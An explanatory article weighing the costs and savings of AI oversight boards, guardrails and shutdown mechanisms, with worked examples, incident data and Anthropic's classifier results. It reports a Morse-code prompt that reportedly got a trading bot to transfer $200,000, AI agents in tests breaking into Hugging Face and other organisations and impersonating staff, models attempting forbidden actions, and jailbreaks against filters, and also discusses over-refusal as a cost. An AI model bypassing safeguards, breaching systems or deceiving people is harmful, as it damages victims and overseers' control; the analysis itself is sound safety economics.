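# Do AI oversight boards, guardrails and shutdown mechanisms cost more than the failures they prevent?

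## When does a safety layer cost more than it saves?

A safety layer is any rule, body, filter or device added to a system to prevent a failure or limit its harm. Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) rely on several at once. Committees review new uses before launch, filters screen a model's inputs and outputs, and operators keep a way to switch the system off. These layers take money or time, or make the service less useful. Supporters consider these drawbacks small compared with the losses the layers prevent, while critics see a burden with little proven effect. Neither side has much data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science, describes the evidence on how well safeguards work in real use as limited, and lists the possible loss of performance or usefulness among the difficulties for policymakers.

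An oversight board is a group with a mandate to review, advise on or veto an organisation's decisions. Examples include ethics committees and a hospital committee that must approve an AI note-taking tool before doctors use it with patients. Governance rules are similar because they also act on decisions, by requiring tests, records or sign-off before work goes ahead. The chipmaker NVIDIA combines the two. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a model with the highest of the company's five risk scores needs a detailed assessment and the approval of an independent committee.

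A guardrail is a technical check that blocks, redirects or flags some of an AI model's inputs, outputs or actions. For example, when a pharmacy's chatbot starts to recommend a dose, a filter might replace the answer with the pharmacist's phone number.

A shutdown mechanism is the technical means and the authority to halt a running system, withdraw a product or pause its development. For example, a retailer that lets an AI agent issue refunds has a shutdown mechanism if a named employee is authorized to stop the agent at any hour and has a working switch.

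### What a layer costs

Direct spending is only the most visible part of a safety layer's overhead. It covers salaries for committee members and compliance staff, and the extra computing that content filters need.

A guardrail slows each answer or action a little, while a review or a pause can hold back a whole product. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), a comparison of filters for AI agents that act in physical settings, measures the guardrail's delay as a latency ratio, which is the average time per task with the guardrail divided by the average time without it. In the model of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a developer moves computing power from customers to safety research, and customers lose services in the meantime. Under one such policy, they lose 4.7 per cent of the value of those services over five years, but 51 per cent over two. The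 estimated loss from the same delay therefore depends heavily on the time horizon the analyst picks.

A false alarm is an intervention when nothing is wrong, such as a filter refusing a harmless request or a safety device stopping a healthy system. Each one does little harm, but the harm adds up. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), a study of AI classifiers, gives the example of a filter that wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless queries, which would degrade the service for millions of users and might drive some of them away.

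Even justified interventions can prevent useful work. In *AgentGuard* (2026), three reviewers classified 300 runs of a coding agent (an AI system that writes and executes software) by comparing its behaviour with and without a guardrail. The guardrail improved safety in 129 runs. Harmless work went undone in 55, and in 29 of those the intervention was justified because it also prevented something abnormal. Researchers call this loss of capability or usefulness a safety tax, and its size depends heavily on design. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), rewriting a model's text to make it safer cut usefulness by 22.3 per cent, whereas guardrails on an agent's actions had no measurable effect on how many tasks it completed.

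Safety layers also use up human attention, which *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) treats as a scarce resource. In its model, an AI agent can act alone or ask, and a human can trust or check, with a penalty for both asking and checking. In an invented scenario from *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026), an AI agent handles 1,644 refunds a day but staff can review only 600, so requiring approval for every refund adds 1,044 cases to the backlog each day. False alarms take up reviewers' time too. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of AI tools that check academic citations, estimates that about 24 in 25 warnings from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 are false when 2 per cent of citations are faulty.

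### What a layer saves

Against the overhead stands the fall in expected loss, which is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its average cost. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, split the expected loss from a single automated decision into three factors:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given failure and level of automation) × average severity

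P(failure) is the chance that the system produces a faulty output. The middle factor is the chance that the fault causes damage, which depends on how much the system is allowed to do without a human. Severity is the cost of that damage.

Their example is a lender whose AI system decides 1,000 applications a month. Three per cent of the decisions are faulty, and each faulty decision that takes effect costs $50,000. With almost full automation, 85 per cent of the faulty decisions take effect, so the expected loss is 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275 per decision, or $1,275,000 a month. Human reviewers who let only 15 per cent of them through reduce the monthly loss to $225,000. The reviewers cost $100,000 a month, so the lender is $950,000 better off. All these figures are made up, and the result depends on the $50,000. At $4,000 per harm, the same reviewers would prevent $84,000 of losses a month,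 which is less than they cost.

Each kind of layer affects different factors in the formula. Boards and governance rules lower the chance of failure when they require testing before launch. They can also lower the chance that a failure causes harm, by barring a system from acting alone, and the severity of that harm, by limiting the system to low-stakes uses. A guardrail on outputs or actions lowers the chance of harm by catching a fault before it takes effect, while a guardrail on inputs prevents some faulty outputs. A shutdown mechanism cannot prevent the original fault, but it lowers the chance of harm if it stops the system before any damage occurs, and limits the losses if it stops the system while they are still growing. Nobody can observe the chance of harm, but engineers can measure how quickly they detect a fault and how long a stop takes, and Srivastava and Sah propose using such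 measurements instead.

Because the factors multiply, each layer that works reduces the loss the next one can prevent. The formula also assumes that the level of automation does not affect how often the system fails. Srivastava and Sah concede that it may, since heavy automation could itself have discouraged testing at Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. They have not yet tested the formula on incident data. Expected loss is also only an average. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), which models cyber risk, points out that it is a lower bound on the true cost for any organisation that fears a large loss more than it values an equal gain.

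### Two filters, worked through

Suppose an AI service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 10 are harmful. Filter A catches nine of the ten and wrongly blocks about 1,000 harmless requests. Each wrong block costs $1 in lost business and annoyance, and the computing costs $800. The operator then considers adding filter B, which has the same accuracy and price, works independently of A, and checks only the requests that A lets through.

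| Per day | Filter A | Filter B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests reaching it | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmful requests stopped | 9 | 0.9 | 9.9 |
| Wrong blocks at $1 each | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Computing | $800 | $800 | $1,600 |
| Total cost | $1,800 | $1,800 | $3,600 |
| Cost per harmful request stopped | $200 | $2,000 | $364 |

A layer's break-even point is the smallest reduction in expected loss that covers its cost, which is $1,800 a day for either filter. Filter A reaches that point if a harmful request does at least $200 of damage on average, and filter B if the average is at least $2,000.

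Now suppose each failure causes $1,000 of damage. Filter A averts $9,000 of damage a day, for a net gain of $7,200. Filter B averts $900 and loses $900. Together they still show a net gain of $6,300, so an operator who looked only at their average cost of $364 per failure averted would approve both without noticing that B loses money. The decision to add or remove a layer depends on its marginal value, the difference it makes given the other layers, rather than on the average value of the whole set. Even if B never missed a failure, it would avert only $1,000 of damage a day at a cost of $1,800.

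Treating the filters as independent is generous, because filters that share blind spots catch less than the table shows. Srivastava therefore credits a second check only with the catch rate that testers measured on attempts the first had missed.

The cost per harmful request stopped also depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of AI monitors, assumes that roughly 8 per cent of real queries are malicious. If 80,000 of the million requests were harmful, filter A would stop 72,000 of them for about two cents each. Those 80,000 would presumably include many requests that would do little damage, whereas the ten in the example represent serious ones. The quality of the filter matters just as much. *Reasoning's Razor* found that one trained safety classifier caught 40.0 per cent of harmful texts when it was limited to false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless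 ones. At the same limit, it caught only 13.8 per cent when it reasoned step by step first. A filter that matched the 40.0 per cent result would stop four of the ten harmful requests, wrongly block about 10,000 harmless ones, and cost $2,700 per harmful request stopped.

Rare harm also means that most blocks are mistakes. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, derives how well a tool must separate real cases from the rest when real cases are rare. If one case in 100 is real, the tool must flag real cases at 99 times the rate it flags others for half its warnings to be right. With one harmful request in 100,000, the required ratio is about 100,000. Filter A's ratio is 900, and only nine of its 1,009 blocks are correct. It still pays for itself at $1,000 per harmful request, because a wrong block costs a thousandth as much as a harmful event the layer fails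 to catch. A high share of false alarms therefore doesn't prove that a layer is wasteful unless the alarms are expensive, as they are when a person must look into each one.

A result from the economics of computer security offers a rough ceiling on such budgets. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions about how spending lowers the chance of a breach, the best budget never exceeds about 37 per cent of the expected loss and is often far smaller. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the result to controls on AI agents. In the two-filter example, with damage of $1,000 per harmful request, the unprotected service expects to lose $10,000 a day, so the ceiling is $3,700. The two filters together cost $3,600, which is under the ceiling even though filter B is wasteful. The ceiling also assumes that an organisation can raise spending in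 small steps, each reducing the loss by less than the one before. A filter that can only be bought whole may be worth buying even if it exceeds the ceiling. At $220 of damage per harmful request, filter A would cost 82 per cent of the expected loss and still save $180 a day more than it costs.

Srivastava's refund scenario also includes the useful work lost to a safety layer. The agent saves $4 of staff time per refund, but one refund in 100 is an unsafe attempt, and each attempt that succeeds costs $200. Without controls, the expected loss is about $1.2 million a year. If staff review 600 of the 1,644 daily refunds, they avert $372,300 of that loss, but their time costs $394,200 and the reviews use up another $438,000 of the labour the agent was supposed to save, so this layer costs more than twice what it prevents. Automated checks that pass doubtful cases to a person avert about $867,000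 and cost $42,568 to run, though they wrongly block 594 refunds a year.

Even with the automated checks, the expected loss is $333,033, which is more than the $300,000 limit set by the organisation in the scenario. Srivastava treats this limit as a separate test, which a good return cannot override. An organisation may therefore have reason to buy more protection than break-even alone would justify, or to have the agent handle fewer refunds.

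### Counting failures that did not happen

In the invented examples, we know how many harms were averted, but in real life nobody can directly observe what would have happened without the layer. A log from filter A would show 1,009 blocked requests. Given time, staff could pick out the nine harmful ones, but they could not tell which of those nine blocks prevented damage, because one user may have lacked the means to act and another may have found the same answer elsewhere. A year without accidents could mean that the layer worked or that there was no danger to begin with.

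A dangerous system can also do little damage because safeguards stop it. In one test in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.1 model attempted forbidden actions at a rate of 82 per cent, but these took effect at a rate of 41 per cent because checks outside the model stopped the rest. Counting only the actions that took effect would miss half of the attempts and the benefit of the checks. Larger-scale estimates depend on an assumed baseline. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies the number of attempted cyberattacks by their success rate and by the harm per success. Depending on the baseline, its estimate of the additional harm from AI ranges from $7.9 billion to $78.7 billion.

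Randomised trials give the strongest evidence of how much a safety layer saves in use, followed by before-and-after comparisons, near misses, adversarial tests, surveys and expert guesses.

A randomised trial randomly assigns people or requests to a version with the safety layer or one without it, and the group without it shows what would happen if the layer were absent. The same method can measure the danger that a layer guards against. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks of the kind involved in reconstructing a virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 5.2 per cent of those with access to AI models completed all three core tasks, against 6.6 per cent of those with the internet alone, a difference that chance could easily explain. Some of the models had their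 biological safeguards removed for the trial. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it cannot show how much later models help.

Before-and-after comparisons are cheaper, but other changes over the same period, such as a new model or a different mix of users, can also affect the result. Comparing places that adopt a rule on different dates partly solves this problem. Srivastava and Sah propose this design for studying human review requirements.

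Near misses are failures that someone caught before they did damage. They are better evidence than laboratory tests because they come from real use, but they include only what the safety layer caught. Calculating a rate also requires the number of decisions the system made, which public collections of AI incidents rarely provide. Aviation has a mature system for reporting near misses confidentially. According to Srivastava and Sah, the equivalents for AI in healthcare and content moderation are less standardised.

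In an adversarial test, testers plant harmful requests and count how many get through. Srivastava calculates that if a control stops all of 59 planted attempts, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it stops at least 95 per cent of attempts of that kind. Such a test may be the best source for a catch rate, but it does not measure the other inputs to a cost comparison, such as how often such attempts occur in ordinary traffic, how many harmless requests the control blocks, and how attackers adapt to it.

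Researchers can survey the people who run a safety layer about what it has prevented. Respondents may know of incidents that are not in any database, but they cannot see what would have happened without the layer, and many have a stake in the answer. Under Srivastava's rules for expanding an AI system, self-reported evidence about its controls does not count.

Expert guesses are the weakest evidence, although for rare disasters there may be little else. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required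 suppliers of synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders. That is a large benefit, but the estimate covers both measures together, so we can't tell how much each one adds.

Such guesses have erred in both directions. Before the Active Site results came out, Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict them. The median forecast for the group with AI was 27 per cent, five times the actual figure, and the median virologist predicted 40 per cent. By contrast, most participants in the earlier epidemic study thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

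### Whose costs and whose savings

The costs and savings of a safety layer usually fall on more than one party, which the calculations so far have left out. A layer can therefore be worthwhile for society but not for the firm that pays for it. Suppose each harmful request in the filter example costs the firm $150 and other people $900. Filter A saves the firm $1,350 a day but costs it $1,800, so a firm that looks only at its own accounts will leave it out, even though it prevents $9,450 of harm a day in total. A layer can also benefit the firm but leave society worse off. If a harmful request costs the firm $250 and nobody else anything, the filter saves the firm $2,250 a day, which is more than the $1,800 it pays. But if each wrong block also costs the refused user $1 in wasted time, the full cost is $2,800 a day, which is more than the filter saves.

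*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company supplies a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Accidents hurt the firms, and the supplier earns only the fees it negotiates with them. Safety training by the supplier helps every firm, but the supplier recovers only part of that benefit through fees, so it may spend less than would be best for the industry or the wider market. The firms, by contrast, generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. This is not necessarily more than would be best for customers. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum raises safety spending, but a strict one lowers profits and may slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market. The analysis covers ordinary errors such as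 toxic replies, not catastrophes.

A cost-benefit calculation for society has to include deaths and injuries, so it needs a monetary value for risk to life. Many public agencies use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount an agency is prepared to spend to prevent one expected death. It applies to small risks spread over many people, not to the life of any known person. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their own risk of death by one in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives that figure for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. At that value, leaving out injuries and property damage, a $50 million safety layer for self-driving cars would be worth its cost if it prevented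 four expected deaths, but not three.

Agencies can also decline to put a monetary value on a benefit. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped calculating the monetary value of lives saved when it sets rules on fine particles and ozone, saying its past valuations were too uncertain. When an agency leaves out a benefit for this reason, that benefit counts as zero in the comparison with costs.

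## How much do AI failures cost?

Two large public databases count AI incidents, but reliable figures for what those incidents cost are scarce. Lawsuits, company disclosures and surveys provide cost figures for some of them.

### Why incident counts are not failure rates

The AI Incident Database, a public collection launched in 2020, covers harms and near harms from AI systems in real use. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide whether AI played a large enough part for the incident to qualify. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field by a Stanford University institute, gives 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. Editors keep revising the records for past years, so the totals change over time. TechRound reported 346 incidents for 2025 from the same database, 179 of which involved deepfakes, which are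 realistic fake images, audio or video.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a larger and mostly automated monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, its supplier processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. The models then classify each article, and each event takes the label most of its articles received. The OECD does not check whether the articles are accurate. Stanford HAI reports that the monitor's monthly count of incidents peaked at 435 in January 2026.

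By September 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards, but some of the hazards are only statements about AI. One is a warning by the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic that AI agents could soon take over the internet. Two other entries, both dated 12 September, cover the same call by AI company leaders to slow development.

Neither database records how much people use AI, so the number of incidents can rise while the rate of incidents per use falls. Incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 55 per cent between 2024 and 2025. If AI use doubled in that time, the rate would have fallen by about 22 per cent.

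The counts also depend on where editors look. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists 148 entries added to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026. An earlier roundup by Atherton gave 108 for the three months to January. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, because he had searched local news there for older cases. Those 15 equal more than a third of the increase. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

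The counts also do not measure cost, since a false report of an actor's death and a platform linked to $75 million in scam proceeds each count as one incident. Many entries describe harm that the system's operator could not have prevented. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the database's entries, tags 51 per cent as intentionally caused. A bank's ethics committee cannot stop a criminal from cloning a customer's voice, although a guardrail at the company that supplies the cloning software might. Some entries describe harm caused by a safeguard, which belongs with the costs of safeguards rather than the losses they could avert. Atherton, for example, lists a report that the chat platform Discord's automated moderation wrongly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images.

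### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much a single automated system can cost. Between 2015 and 2019, the federal government used it to look for overpaid welfare benefits and wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing money. The system followed fixed rules and was not a trained AI model, but any system that makes official decisions at scale could fail in the same way.

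The Federal Court approved a second robodebt settlement on 23 June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives the amounts for both settlements, and The Nightly's *Robodebt scandal* gives the value of the forgiven debts.

| Cost to the federal government | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Debts refunded or cancelled | 1,760 |
| Compensation distributed in 2022 | 112 |
| Compensation approved in 2026 | 475 |
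| Legal costs of the second settlement | 13.5 |
| Running the second settlement, at most | 60 |
| Total | 2,420.5 |

This matches the more than A$2.4 billion reported in The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). However, refunded and cancelled debts make up 73 per cent of that total. The government had no right to that money, so giving it up corrected the error without adding to society's losses. The other A$660.5 million, which taxpayers pay, is closer to the cost of the failure itself.

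That smaller figure still leaves out much of the harm. About 125,000 registered claimants will share the A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each, but the scheme affected about 450,000 people. The New Daily reports that some victims went without food and others took their own lives. The table includes no value for those deaths.

A guardrail that checked each debt notice against the system's rules would have achieved little, because the rules were unlawful. A legal review with the power to block the launch could have prevented almost all of the loss, and a shutdown mechanism could have limited it once complaints began. Either would have needed honest information from the people running the scheme. A royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, later found that officials had tried to mislead investigations into it.

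In hindsight, a thorough review costing A$20 million would have broken even with just a 3 per cent chance of stopping the scheme and preventing the A$660.5 million loss. But a government cannot know in advance which scheme will fail. If one in 100 schemes fails this badly, reviewing all 100 at A$20 million each costs A$2 billion, three times the loss they could prevent. At A$1 million each, the reviews cost A$100 million and break even if they have a 15 per cent chance of stopping the bad scheme.

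### Two losses from automated trading

In May 2026, a user of the social network X reportedly got a trading bot to transfer $200,000 in crypto tokens by writing a prompt in Morse code, according to Atherton's roundup. The bot was linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Atherton does not say who bore the loss. A filter for suspicious wording might have missed the coded message, but a guardrail on the bot's actions could have capped the size of transfers or held large ones for human approval.

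A shutdown mechanism matters more when losses grow quickly. In a 2012 failure, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million, an average of almost $10 million a minute. If the loss grew at a steady rate, stopping the system after five minutes would have limited it to about $49 million. The firm bore the loss itself, so it had a strong financial reason to pay for a faster shutdown.

### AI agents that broke into real systems

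In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the incident was costing OpenAI millions. *OpenAI faces significant costs and scrutiny following Hugging Face hacking incident* (Performance Golf, 2026), an AI-generated news summary, reports that OpenAI's investigation used three million hours of computing on specialised chips, worth between $4 million and $15 million depending on the hardware. This second-hand figure covers only the investigation, not repairs at Hugging Face or the pauses in OpenAI's training that followed.

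The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports a much larger figure. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to commit $100 million of computing power so that the Hugging Face community could build cyber defences. The figure is not a measured loss, and Delangue did not ask for damages. TechSpot reported at the time that OpenAI had not publicly agreed. No estimate of Hugging Face's own losses appears to be public.

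According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the guardrails on the company's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, OpenAI already had the missing safeguard and could have extended it to its internal tests without developing anything new. But this is the company's own judgement after the event, and detecting an attack stops it only if someone or something acts on the warning.

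On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes the breaches to misconfigured tests, which suggests that checking the test setup could have prevented them. Red Sky Alliance's *Four Disclosures, One Pattern* compares the OpenAI and Anthropic cases with similar disclosures by Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. In some of these cases the model defeated a control, so the remedy is a stronger one. In others there was no control, and even a basic one may be enough.

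No cost figure has come to light for Anthropic's three breaches, the reported case involving Australia's Medicare portal, or a more recent incident in the AI Incident Database. In that incident, in late October, agents run by the testing firm Trajectory Labs tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. Someone at each affected organisation presumably spent time investigating, so the cost is unknown rather than zero.

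### Surveys by companies that sell a remedy

Many headline figures for AI losses come from surveys that vendors commission. WitnessAI (2026), which sells AI security software, surveyed 300 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Forty-three per cent said AI-related incidents had cost $2 million or more in the past year, and 17 per cent put the annual cost between $10 million and $24.9 million. Even if all of that 17 per cent, about 51 people, are right, the losses they reported could total anywhere from $510 million to $1.27 billion.

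These totals are hard to reconcile with another answer in the survey. Only 21 per cent of the executives said that their most significant security incident had cost $1 million or more, so at least 22 per cent must have reached $2 million without a security incident that large. They could have done so only through three or more smaller incidents or through expensive failures of another kind.

The share of organisations reporting any incident also varies widely between surveys. WitnessAI found that 86 per cent of respondents had investigated at least one AI-related security or operational incident in the past year. In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, 8 per cent of organisations reported AI incidents in 2025. The surveys differ in their samples and questions. Stanford HAI cites the OECD's definition of an incident, which requires actual harm, whereas a company can investigate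 an event that turns out to be harmless.

Paligo (2026), which sells software for managing the documents that AI systems draw on, surveyed 411 business leaders in Britain, the United States, Germany and the Benelux countries in October 2026. Fourteen per cent (about 58 people) said incorrect or unreliable AI outputs had caused direct financial loss or affected revenue. The survey did not measure the overall financial cost.

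Paligo's press release states that 49 per cent of respondents reported a consequence for safety, compliance or reputation. That figure is the sum of three groups (17, 17 and 15 per cent), but respondents could choose several answers, so it may count some of them more than once. The true share could be as low as 19 per cent, the minimum Paligo gives elsewhere in the release.

Both sponsors have an interest in the results because each sells a product for the problem it describes. WitnessAI concludes that companies need to see how their staff and AI agents use AI, and Paligo concludes that most AI errors come from poor source material. The answers may still be honest, but the sponsors chose the questions and decided which results to publicise.

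Self-reported losses are also hard to add up across companies. A software supplier and its customer may both report the same failure, as may two executives at one company. Many respondents are guessing, since only 27 per cent in Paligo's survey said their organisation measured the time it spent checking AI answers. The relevant loss is the extra loss from using AI, so an analyst would have to subtract the losses from mistakes staff would have made without it.

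Paligo's figures on staff time are more useful for a company's own calculation. Of the 334 respondents who had encountered errors, 51 per cent said that a typical error took at least five hours to investigate and correct. At an assumed $60 an hour, such an error costs at least $300. A company can check that estimate against its own timesheets, but can't learn much from it about rare, expensive failures.

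### How a few large losses distort the average

Six entries in Atherton's roundup show how much one large case can change the average. Five involve about $2,000, $13,000, $14,000, $200,000 and nearly $1 million, and the sixth is the platform linked to $75 million in scam proceeds. Taken at face value, the six total about $76.2 million, and the largest accounts for 98 per cent of that. The average is $12.7 million with the largest entry and about $246,000 without it.

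An organisation that relies on its own recent history can therefore misjudge its risk badly. Suppose a company has 20 small failures a year, costing $10,000 each, and a 5 per cent chance each year of one failure that costs $20 million. Its expected loss is $200,000 + 0.05 × $20 million = $1.2 million a year. It is considering a safety layer that costs $500,000 a year and would halve both the number of small failures and the chance of a large one. To estimate the benefit, it looks at its losses over the past five years.

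| Per year | Five years with no large failure | Five years with one large failure | True expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | $200,000 | $4,200,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Estimated saving from the layer | $100,000 | $2,100,000 | $600,000 |
| Cost of the layer | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Estimated net gain | −$400,000 | $1,600,000 | $100,000 |

The chance of five years without a large failure is 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent. After five such years, the company would reject a layer that is worth buying. The chance of exactly one large failure is 20 per cent, and the company might then be willing to pay up to $2.1 million a year for a layer that saves $600,000.

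Combining the records of many similar companies would give a better estimate, because large failures would appear at closer to their true frequency. Insurers do this for fires and car accidents. Doing the same for AI would require companies to report the cost of each failure and how heavily they use their systems, even in years without failures. Even then, no one could use the combined records to estimate the cost of a kind of disaster that has never happened.

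## What do guardrails on AI models cost, and what do they stop?

A company can measure how many requests its guardrail refuses and how much computing it uses more easily than it can estimate the cost of the failures the guardrail prevents. Anthropic has published detailed figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters that keep its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude is already trained to refuse requests for such help, so the filters are meant to catch jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or arranging a request so that a model answers anyway.

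### How a filter works

A classifier is an AI model that sorts text into categories. Anthropic's classifiers score how likely each conversation is to be harmful, and the system blocks anything that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests, so the share of attacks blocked means little without the share of harmless requests blocked at the same threshold.

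In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a list of rules, which they call a constitution. Some rules describe forbidden content, such as how to buy restricted chemicals, and others describe permitted content, such as high-school chemistry. A language model wrote example conversations for each rule, and they trained the filters on these conversations. Adding the harmless examples made the filters more than 40 per cent better at resisting attacks.

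The 2025 system had two filters. One checked the user's request, and the other checked Claude's answer as Claude wrote it. Users therefore did not have to wait for the whole answer to be checked, but some harmful text could appear before the filter stopped the answer. In a test, this happened in 1.17 per cent of about 10,000 answers to attacks.

An early prototype of Anthropic's filters refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for a usable product. The team then added more rules about harmless content, reset the thresholds and built the filters from a smaller model. In a test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks, the improved filters cut the success rate from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. They raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the work, reports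 that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant. It amounted to 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

Those figures are for filters that covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues report that the same design refused about 1.74 per cent of traffic when its rules covered a wider range of weapons. The share of traffic a filter refuses depends on how much it has to cover as well as on how well engineers build it.

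### How a cascade saves money

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a compute-heavy filter on all of them is wasteful. A cascade first screens every conversation with a filter that uses little compute, then runs the heavier filter only on the conversations that were flagged.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade in which a cheap check runs on every exchange (a request and its answer) and an expensive check, costing about three times as much, runs on about 10 per cent of them. If the cheap check costs one unit per exchange, the cascade costs 1,000,000 + 100,000 × 3 = 1,300,000 units for a million exchanges. Running only the expensive check on all of them would cost 3,000,000 units.

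The cheap check accounts for 77 per cent of that cost, so the team replaced it with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes as it writes. The probe costs almost nothing to run and passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the expensive check. The total cost falls to 55,000 × 3 = 165,000 units, about an eighth of the first cascade's cost, which matches the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

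The probe can flag many harmless exchanges without blocking them, because a flag only sends the exchange to a second check that uses more compute. Of every million exchanges, the probe flags 55,000, and the final system refuses only about 500 of those. An attack the probe misses never reaches the second check, so engineers have to give the probe a low threshold for flagging.

The earlier example assumed that filters A and B had no blind spots in common, but here the team measured the overlap. On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, the probe's scores agreed less with the expensive filter's scores than two ordinary filters' scores agreed with each other. Averaging the probe and the expensive filter stopped more attacks than either did alone. Cunningham and colleagues report that OpenAI also uses a cascade, but that its first check looks for sensitive topics such as biology rather than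 for jailbreaks.

### What the headline figures compare

Anthropic's summary of the 2026 work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports about 1 per cent more computing, refusal of 0.05 per cent of harmless requests, and an 87 per cent fall in refusals. The paper adds a 40-fold reduction in computing and a relative computing load of 3.5 per cent. These figures have different baselines, as the paper's results for four systems show.

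| System | Computing (previous generation = 100) | Traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts to break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One filter that sees request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two filters | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The 3.5 per cent is a share of the computing the previous filters used, not of the computing Claude uses. If the previous filters added 23.7 per cent to Claude's computing, the new ones add about 0.8 per cent, which fits the company's figure of roughly 1 per cent. The company's figure is for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, a large model. The same filter would add a larger percentage to a smaller model's computing.

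The saving is 40-fold relative to the single filter, the most expensive design in the table, and about 29-fold relative to the previous generation.

The 87 per cent fall in refusals is from 0.38 per cent to 0.05 per cent, but the 0.38 comes from the 2025 study, which used a different model and a small sample. The previous generation in the table refused 0.073 per cent of traffic, so the closest comparison shows a fall of about 32 per cent. The final system also refuses more than the cascade without the probe, so part of its saving in computing came from accepting more refusals.

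The 0.05 per cent is the share of all requests that the filters would have refused in a December 2025 trial, when they scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the background. A few of those requests may have been real attacks, but it is reasonable to treat every refusal as a false alarm when estimating costs.

### How hard are the filters to beat?

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack each system. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a serious vulnerability if it works on more than five of eight forbidden questions and gets answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model would give. The outsiders found 73 per cent fewer serious vulnerabilities per attempt in the final system than in the previous generation.

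With so few events, the difference could be luck. If the two systems were equally strong and the 14 vulnerabilities fell at random among their 893,000 attempts, the final system would have one or none about 15 per cent of the time. The same calculation for the final system and the cascade without the probe gives about 50 per cent, so the results cannot show that the probe made the system harder to beat.

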